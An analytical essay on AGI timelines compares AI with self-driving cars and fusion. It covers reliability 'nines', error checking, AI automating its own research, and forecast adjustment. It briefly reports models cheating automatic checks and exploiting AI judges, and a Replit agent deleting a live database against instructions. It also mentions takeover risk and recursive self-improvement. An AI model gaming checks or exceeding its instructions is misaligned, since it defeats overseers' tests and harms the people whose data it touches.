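He couldn't have learned much from one ride, because even a fairly unreliable car will usually complete a short trip. In 2015 Google's test cars averaged about 1,250 miles between disengagements. At that rate, about 98% of 20-mile trips would finish without one. A company can also choose the route for a demonstration, while paying passengers choose their own. Karpathy calls the difference the demo-to-product gap, and thinks it is especially large where failure has very serious consequences.

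Karpathy explains the gap with what he calls the march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each new nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and he thinks each takes about as much work as the one before. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines, and he said there were more to go.

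At Tesla's pace, an AI agent that needed three more nines of reliability would take five to seven and a half years to reach them. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the nines would come faster if effort grew. Five nines that would take five years at constant effort would take about 2.2 years if effort doubled every year. METR's time horizons also suggest a faster pace. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, requiring each extra nine cuts the length of the tasks it can do to about a thirteenth, and the recent trend would make up that loss in about 13 months. This estimate is rough because METR's tasks can't measure reliability as high as 99.9%.

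In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that self-driving cars can always gain more nines of reliability, but thought Waymo already worked very well. He also pointed out that Karpathy was not a pessimist by ordinary standards, since Karpathy expected AGI in about ten years. Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times longer than those at San Francisco AI parties.

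Karpathy also said that while a bug in a hobby project harms nobody, a mistake in software used by millions could leak their Social Security numbers. He sees almost no limit to the possible damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. People made that mistake, but an AI maintaining the same software could make a similar one.

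Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that coding agents would be much harder to release if they had to meet that standard. Karpathy replied that an agent could very easily break an important system once every seven years. They agreed that an agent would get through seven years of work much sooner than a person, because it writes code constantly. Seven working years come to about 14,000 hours. A company running 1,000 agents around the clock, each at human speed, would do that much work every 14 hours.

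### Why programmers can afford mistakes

Human programmers often make mistakes, yet companies still get fairly reliable software from them. Looking back on his lost bet, Christiano attributed this to programmers writing tests and thinking carefully about their code, whereas a driver makes a long series of snap judgements without being able to check them. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the most important part of the job is not failing in the rare hard ones. Christiano thinks most jobs are different. In software, he expects exceptional moments to matter more for their opportunities than for the risk of mistakes.

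Christiano did warn, based on driving, that the gap between a pretty good system and one good enough to use is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest. He expects the same throughout machine learning.

AI can also learn more easily when its mistakes do little harm. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (spring 2026), Karpathy attributed models' strength in mathematics and programming to training on work that a computer can verify. A model can fail a million programming exercises without hurting anyone, whereas a self-driving car can crash safely only in a simulator, which may leave out situations its makers didn't think of. The harm that mistakes do therefore affects how soon AI becomes capable, as well as how soon people trust it.

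Failed fusion experiments rarely endanger anyone, but progress was still slow because another attempt may require a new machine. Most AI work can be retried quickly and cheaply.

### A hundred steps in a row

Even small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, errors occur independently, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is then the reliability of one step raised to the power of 100:

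| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

One more nine turns an agent that usually fails at this task into one that usually succeeds.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step gets about one step in 100 wrong. If a checker examines every step, catches 90% of errors and has the agent redo those steps, only about one error per 1,000 steps gets through. The chance of success then rises from 37% to 90%, as it would if the agent's own reliability rose to 99.9%.

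This check adds very little work. The agent redoes about one step per task on average, or about six if the checker also rejects 5% of good steps by mistake. A car can't redo a step after pulling out in front of a lorry.

Checking an agent's work along the way is more effective than checking only the finished result, because it finds errors before the agent builds on them. If a checker sees only finished results and catches 90% of the flawed ones, and the agent starts again after each rejection, the agent needs 2.3 attempts on average, and 15% of the results that pass are still wrong.

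### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A check can replace a nine only if the checker notices errors that the agent missed. Suppose that some errors look right to both of them, perhaps because the checker is a copy of the same model, and that each check catches 90% of the rest. For an agent with 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing the task is:

| Share of errors that look right to the checker | No check | One check | Two checks |
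|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| A tenth | 37% | 83% | 90% |
| Half | 37% | 58% | 60% |

If the checker shares half of the agent's errors, no number of such checks can raise the success rate above 61%.

Asking the same model again leaves many errors in place. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how 21 models answered differently worded versions of the same questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the median model answered at least one other wording correctly for 64% of the problems it had first got wrong, but it answered most of the wordings correctly for only 28%. Someone who asked in several ways and accepted the majority answer would therefore have corrected only that 28% of the model's mistakes, and would also have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

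A checker that works differently from the agent should share fewer of its errors. Running a program can expose a bug in code that looked fine on the page, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Ordinary checking programs have bugs, and one in CrowdStrike's update checker let a faulty update through. Models can also cheat automatic checks, as some did in METR's tests.

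People can be poor checkers too, especially of a system that rarely fails. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and investigators found that its safety driver had been looking at a phone. An office reviewer who has read 200 faultless reports may also start to skim. If an agent's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% but a reviewer who used to catch 90% of its errors stops checking, as many errors get through as before.

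### Common sense and hand-built cars

Patel gave Karpathy another reason to expect AI to spread faster than self-driving cars did. Car companies spent much of their time on basic perception and on giving the software enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a road. Today's language and vision models already have some of this ability, so Patel thought using AI for a new kind of work would be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

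Karpathy wasn't sure how much ability models bring to a new job, because they still make mistakes and have many gaps. But he agreed that they have more general intelligence than driving software. He added that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one sense, since its abilities don't come from a more general system trained at scale. This supports much of Patel's argument, because it suggests that having to build those abilities separately caused part of the delay in self-driving cars.

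In the Sequoia interview, Karpathy gave an example of how uneven a model's common sense can be. Opus 4.7 could rework a program of 100,000 lines, but when someone asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, it recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Many jobs involve questions that take this kind of common sense, and an employer can't easily list them all in advance.

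Someone who thinks hand-built design delayed self-driving cars could also object that we can learn little from the delay about language models. In many older driving systems, separate programs recognised objects, predicted their movements and planned a route between them. Engineers connected these programs by hand and wrote rules for unusual cases. If the first program mistook a plastic bag for a rock, the planner could brake for it. Language models learn in a more unified way, as do driving systems trained end to end, in which a single network learns to go from camera images to steering and all its parts improve together as it sees more examples.

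Tesla has tried end-to-end training. In early 2024 it began giving customers a version of its driving software that, according to Musk, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with neural networks. Two years later its robotaxis were still far behind Waymo's. The motion-prediction models in the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues needed another part of the system to identify nearby road users first, and didn't work from camera images.

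The comparison is imperfect because the companies also use different sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars use lasers and radar too. Karpathy still thinks Tesla's approach will scale better, though thezvi sees little sign of that so far. End-to-end training may still prove better, but it hasn't let Tesla skip the work of reaching the last nines of reliability. Separate modules also let engineers test and repair one without changing the others.

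AI agents aren't trained entirely end to end either. Developers connect a language model to search tools, files, payment systems and written instructions, and errors can arise at each connection. The objection is a good reason to expect faster progress in the model's general abilities, but a weaker reason to expect a reliable product soon afterwards.

### Right once and right every time

Even the best models are inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model can't do well by getting only one version of each right.

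The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. When one success among those attempts was enough, all five scored 100%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

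Random mistakes could cause much of this drop. A model that got a random 3% of questions wrong would answer four in a row correctly about 89% of the time, which is close to the average of 85.8%. The leading models therefore seem able to answer these questions but sometimes get them wrong. A second try can fix that kind of mistake, as long as a person or program can recognise the right answer.

The failure rate would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that people would find absurd. But they tested only single answers, without tools or long tasks, so an agent on a real job would have many more chances to make a mistake.

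Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. This weakness is more serious for driving than for desk work that is mostly text, and it fits Christiano's view that perception could be harder for AI than engineering. But it also affects the many office tasks that involve reading charts, scanned forms and screens.

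### Karpathy's agents in 2026

Karpathy had just predicted a decade of work on agents, but his experience with coding agents changed within months of his October interview. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that Karpathy had been writing 80% of his code himself, but by December 2025 was delegating 80% to agents. By March, he had hardly typed a line of code since December. He told Sequoia that the agents' code had started to come out fine, and that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it.

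Much of this was for side projects, where mistakes do little harm. In the same interview, he distinguished "vibe coding", which lets anyone make software by describing it, from "agentic engineering", in which professionals use agents without lowering their standards. Professionals remain responsible for security holes even when agents write the code. He still wanted people to decide on the design and oversee the agents, which he compared to interns.

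He gave an example from MenuGen, his app that makes pictures of the dishes on a menu. Customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment company. The code his agent wrote matched each payment to an account by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would have paid without receiving credits. If the same agent had written a test, it might have used one address for both, and the test would have passed.

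An agent can also do harm that no test would prevent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The customer later restored the data, and Replit said it would keep test databases separate from live ones. Replit could make its agent's mistakes easier to undo even though it couldn't make the agent perfectly reliable.

These cases can't show how often agents make serious mistakes in production software, or whether they make them more often than people do. They support Karpathy's claim that such software resembles driving in some ways, though Replit's customer got his data back. Karpathy may also be less impartial now than when he made that claim, since he joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

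### Which jobs resemble driving

A job resembles driving if a mistake can do serious harm before anyone can catch it and nobody can undo it afterwards. This has little to do with whether the worker sits at a desk:

| Work | Chance to catch a mistake first | Can someone undo it? | Like driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker can test every step | Yes | No |
| Drafting a report | A colleague can read it before it goes out | Usually | No |
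| Changing payment software | Tests can run first, and a few users can try it | Refunds, yes; leaked data, no | Partly |
| Answering customers by phone | Little, because the customer hears it at once | Usually | Partly |
| Directing ambulances | A few seconds | Often not | Yes |
| Controlling air traffic | A few seconds | No | Yes |

Companies can make some jobs less like driving by changing how they do them so that a mistake does less harm. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to all the affected customers at once, and later began releasing such updates in stages. If it had started with 1% of them, the update might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. An ambulance service can't limit the harm this way when it makes a decision about a single patient.

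Even in jobs that resemble driving, the risk of serious mistakes delays the use of AI more than it delays AI's ability to do the job. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 emergency calls, its developer needs about 30,000 test calls without a failure. Many copies of the AI could handle that many simulated calls in a day, whereas a car company also needs to drive real miles. An ambulance service would still have to decide whether the simulated callers were realistic enough, and it might reasonably want years of supervised use before letting the AI handle calls alone.

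Some desk work is hard for almost the opposite reason, because nobody knows for years whether it was done well. A manager who hires the wrong people or a scientist who picks an unpromising question has plenty of time to reconsider, but sees few signs that anything is wrong. Karpathy thinks almost everything can eventually be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a panel of AI judges for writing. But he had warned in an October interview that a model trained for too long against an AI judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In thezvi's summary of the interview, the model might write "dhdhdhdh" because the judge gives it a high score.

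A forecast of when AI will do most programming and mathematics can therefore leave out much of the delay that rare errors caused for self-driving cars. But AGI must also manage people and choose research questions. In that work, AI can't learn from its mistakes as quickly, and a checker may not recognise a good answer. Self-driving cars offer little guidance on how long AI will take to learn such work, because a driver usually finds out about a serious mistake at once.

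## Can AI speed up its own development in a way cars and reactors could not?

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments on computers and deciding what to try next. AI models can now do some of this work, so a better model can shorten the time it takes to make the next one, and that model may shorten the time again. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI develops its successors without people, recursive self-improvement. Sales can also fund better models, but this loop could speed up progress even if sales stayed flat.

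A car that drives perfectly can't help design a better car, because driving cars and designing them take different skills. A fusion reactor can't design its successor either. But both fields had weaker ways of speeding up their own development.

### Fleet data and plasma control

In April 2019, at the event where Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year, Karpathy explained how Tesla's cars helped improve their own software. In one example, the software treated a bicycle mounted on the back of a car as a separate object. Engineers collected similar images from the fleet, people labelled them correctly, and Tesla retrained the software and sent it back to the cars.

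This loop weakens as the software improves, because better software makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose 500,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day. If the software fails once every 1,000 miles, the company can collect 15,000 failures a day. If it fails once every million miles, the company can collect 15. The cars also supplied only examples. People still had to decide which ones to look for and how to improve the software, because software that drove better couldn't do that work.

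Fusion researchers have used AI to control plasmas. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that a neural network trained in a simulator could control the 19 magnetic coils of a small tokamak in Lausanne and hold its plasma in several shapes. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used AI on an American tokamak to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

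Controllers like these help physicists get more out of a machine they already have, but a much higher gain usually requires a new machine. German physicists used computers to design the twisted magnets of Wendelstein 7-X, a fusion experiment that started up in 2015, but assembling it still took more than a million hours of work. By contrast, a new AI model is software, and its developer can train it on computers it already has or can rent. AI agents will probably help car and fusion engineers too, but forecasters in 2016 could not count on that.

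### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The company's researchers used agents more in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

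OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

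OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which jobs to give agents. California's disengagement figures had the same weakness.

OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's daily use would cost $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

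Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a different measure, the share of research work that AI leads. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026; Chinese for "Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of its internal AI research and development") reports that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, and compares the grades of AI involvement to the levels of driving automation.

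### Choosing the experiments

If agents only carried out instructions, people would still have to choose every experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can also make those choices, using eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming so that the model's own coding skill didn't affect its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

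The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

However, the models' final scores were still doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true if an expert's results level off as compute increases. Near that plateau, even a slightly higher score could take the expert several times as much compute, so a model that reaches it looks several times as efficient. The three-month doubling therefore probably exaggerates how quickly AI is improving at research.

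TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they can judge which research is worth doing. That judgment is harder to measure because experts often disagree. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic collected safety researchers' preferences between research proposals in 92 pairs. Anthropic looked for cases where people agreed, but still estimates that human researchers would match only 77% of the preferences.

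### The steps that stay slow

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI becomes able to do 80% of the work ten times as fast. Eight of the months shrink to 0.8 and the other two stay the same, so the project takes 2.8 months. That makes it about 3.6 times as fast overall. The general formula is:

gain = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here, *a* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster it does that share. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining two months would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 5.

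| Share of the work AI speeds up | Gain if AI is 10 times as fast | Gain if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If AI does research tasks 100 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 95% to 99% triples the overall speedup. Nobody can yet measure that share so precisely, and a small error in it would badly distort a forecast. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and limit progress.

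The slow steps can also get longer. If people needed an extra month to check the agents' work, the project would take 3.8 months and the gain would fall to 2.6. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which human review absorbed the efficiency gains from coding agents. OpenAI had a similar problem in October, when it released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

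### Too few chips for experiments

The example assumes that only labour limits research, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. In this model, if compute stays fixed, the rate at which researchers find better methods rises with the square root of their labour. A 3.6-fold gain in labour would let them find better methods only 1.9 times as fast.

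AI also improves because companies train it with more compute, which faster research doesn't provide. Cotra estimates that better methods would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. On the same assumptions, if AI did 80% of researchers' work ten times as fast, and better methods therefore arrived 1.9 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

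The TasteVal result is important because AI can ease the shortage of compute by choosing experiments better. A researcher who gets the same result from half the compute effectively has twice as many chips.

### One laboratory's speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured overall progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

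If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer the same figure from METR's report. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

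They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

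Their simpler methods extend recent trends, such as Anthropic's automation grades and its staff's reported speed-ups, and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. These dates are fairly close together, but they depend heavily on about a year of data from one company. Cruise's disengagement figures improved almost tenfold a year for two years and then slowed sharply. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on work with vaguer goals may not have accelerated as much.

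Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. Cotra calculates that overall progress could have doubled only if AI made researchers about ten times as fast, partly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But when OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents make each person only about 1.7 times as productive. Either the two companies differ greatly or at least one of these questions measures the speed-up poorly.

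### Measuring from inside the company

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies or depends on their cooperation. Anthropic calculated its 26% from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each task, and a separate Claude model graded the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published assessment. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether a shortage of compute will soon slow the loop.

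People can also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but staff may still misjudge how much time the tools save them.

A company might overstate its speed if it is selling shares, or understate it if it has promised precautions above a certain speed. In early November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

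### Ege Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil had explained some of his doubts in 2025 essays, arguing that research labour is a poor substitute for experimental compute, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon stop helping. He and Matthew Barnett also argued that research takes many skills besides abstract reasoning, and that by the time AI had all of them, it would already have automated much of the rest of the economy.

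The main dispute is over how far labour can make up for scarce compute. In Cotra's model, more labour always helps, though by less and less. If Erdil is right, the gain has a ceiling. METR's estimate doesn't settle this, because progress could be 1.7 times as fast today whether the ceiling is 2 times or 20 times. Mowshowitz takes METR's report to mean that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public can't check the evidence.

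The order in which AI has automated work so far is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's view. In August 2026, Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research work, while AI led far less than a quarter of all work in the economy. But people still choose the company's priorities, and choosing priorities may be one of the last skills AI acquires.

### Earlier dates and a wider range

AI's contribution to its own development passes the three-part test more clearly than early revenue or scaling laws do. AI already does some AI research, cars and reactors gave their builders no equivalent help, and AI's help should make AGI arrive earlier. Forecasters can't use past delays in self-driving and fusion to estimate how large this effect will be.

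But the loop also makes the date harder to predict, because a forecaster has to estimate both how much work remains and how quickly AI will speed it up. The table shows how long AGI would take if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast today, depending on what happened next:

| Work left, in years at the old pace | Pace returns to normal after a year | Pace stays at 1.7 | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
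| 4 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 8 | 7.3 years | 4.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 | 19.3 years | 11.8 years | 3.2 years |

Without the feedback loop, someone who thinks 4 to 20 years of work remain has a fivefold range of dates. With it, the range widens to 1.4 to 19.3 years, or almost fourteenfold, mostly because the early end moves closer.

The AI Futures Project's assessments changed quickly in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in their forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. By November, the project's estimate of AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of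 the scenario. These assessments measured different things, but anyone who relied on the August forecast had to revise it substantially within three months.

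## How far should the old delays still lengthen an AGI forecast?

The delays to self-driving cars and fusion are a reason to forecast a later date for AGI, but AI's differences from them weaken that reason. Someone who accepts both points still has to decide how much weight to give each. People who list the differences already know that the cars and reactors were late, which can make their lists look more persuasive than they are.

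### Differences chosen after the fact

Enthusiasts for any technology can find reasons why it will avoid the delays of earlier ones. In 2016, an enthusiast for self-driving cars could have pointed out that engineers could test a car every day, while fusion researchers waited decades for a new machine, and that drivers were already buying simpler versions of the cars. Both points were true, but self-driving cars still arrived later than predicted.

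The three-part test helps because it checks what the older technologies had when their builders made their forecasts. But it doesn't account for how many differences someone considered before choosing a few. Suppose AI has 20 features that people might mention, none of which affects dates. If each had an even chance of being absent from self-driving, and separately from fusion, then on average five would be absent from both, and their absence would seem to explain both delays perfectly.

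A fairer check applies the same list to technologies that nobody used in drawing it up. In 1961 President Kennedy called for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. The Apollo programme had nothing to sell along the way, and a rocket that fell short of the Moon was of no use. Tesla had early sales and a product that was useful before it was finished, but it still missed Musk's dates. These advantages may still make a date more likely to hold, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

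Sceptics can choose their evidence in hindsight too. In the comments on Bouchard's post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that someone in 1900 could have cited plenty of failed predictions about aeroplanes. About two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright thought flight was 50 years away.

Some recent AI forecasts have been too high and others too low. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

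### Five features, multiplied

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on whether AI's advantages are independent of one another. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't yet considered anything special about AI gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a builder's date for AGI will roughly hold.

The forecaster then needs a likelihood ratio for each feature. This is how common the feature is among technologies whose dates held, divided by how common it is among those whose dates slipped. Suppose AI has five helpful features (gradual usefulness, early sales, predictable returns to compute, freedom from approvals and public testing), each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, the forecaster can multiply them:

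1/4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 are a chance of about 65%. If the five features overlap so much that their combined ratio is only 2, the odds become 1 to 2, a chance of 33%.

The starting chance matters about as much as the overlap. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, or 20%. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, and with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that 4 of 31 self-driving forecasts, or 13%, were not overoptimistic.

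| Starting chance | If the five features are worth 2 together | If they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 23% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 65% |
| 33% | 50% | 79% |

The starting chance also depends on what "roughly hold" means. If a date roughly holds when the wait is at most 50% longer than predicted, Christiano's expectation for robotaxis in ten cities was a success, since they took about 40% longer.

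### Why the features overlap

Three of the five features mostly come from one fact, that unfinished AI is already useful. Companies can therefore sell it early, and outsiders can then test it. Someone who already knows that AI is useful before it is finished learns little from hearing that it also has customers and public test scores.

Suppose that of 100 technologies, 20 arrived roughly on time and 80 were late. Twelve of the 20 became useful gradually, as did 32 of the 80, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Of those 44, 27% arrived on time. Now suppose that 11 of the 12 on-time technologies and 29 of the 32 late ones also had early sales. Of these 40, 27.5% arrived on time. Treating early sales as a second, independent advantage with the same likelihood ratio would have raised the estimate to 36%.

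If the three overlapping features share a single ratio of 1.5, the other two features each need their own. Freedom from approvals should have a ratio near 1, because permits did little to delay cars or reactors. Predictable returns to compute might have a ratio of 1.33, less than 1.5 because fusion had a scaling law and was still late. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 2. Nobody has measured any of them, but 2 seems much easier to defend than 7.6, the product of five independent ratios of 1.5.

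A complete list would also include features that make a forecast AGI date less likely to hold. If the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence divides the odds of a date holding by the same factor of 1.5, the probability falls from 33% to 25%.

### What Christiano learned from a lost bet

After losing his self-driving bet on ten cities, Christiano decided that he should have given it a 30–40% chance instead of 60%, which means dividing his odds by between 2.25 and 3.5. He concluded that he should generally trust sceptical starting assumptions more, but called this a small change in absolute terms.

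One miss provides little evidence about how likely success was. Suppose an observer in 2016 thought the right probability of success was equally likely to be 60% or 30%, an average of 45%. A miss had a 40% chance in the first case and a 70% chance in the second. After the miss, the observer should be 64% confident in the lower figure, and the average falls only to 41%.

In the same 2023 post, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. Self-driving had made him more cautious, but not enough to go below 30%. One reason was that people working on self-driving had thought his 30% by 2023 was too high, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low. This is useful evidence, though he had picked those researchers himself. Another reason was that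 he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, compared with 10 to 20 on cars. A reader objected that more hours don't help if the model behind the forecast is wrong.

By November 2026 Christiano expected much faster progress. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. That is more than nine times his 2023 estimate, which comes to about 3.5% a year when spread evenly over ten years, and superintelligence is a more demanding target. But he also thought it pretty likely that people would need to slow the process in some way. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of a lecture Christiano gave that month, which warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

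Christiano reached this view without reinterpreting self-driving. His main short-term worry is that AI companies are increasingly automating AI development, according to remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### A much larger correction

In October 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. Going from 20% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by about 250. Christiano divided his odds by at most 3.5 because of what he learned from self-driving, so failed forecasts about cars can explain only a small part of Bouchard's confidence. Most of Bouchard's post is about the weaknesses of language models, which he thought would not reach AGI however much companies scaled them up.

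Some of that evidence is now out of date. Bouchard noted that language models had made no new scientific discovery, and that the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and scored almost full marks on the next version of the puzzles. Bouchard had agreed that significant improvement in AI's weak areas would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, so these results should raise Bouchard's estimate. They don't show that AI can learn from as few examples as a person, which Bouchard's definition of AGI also requires.

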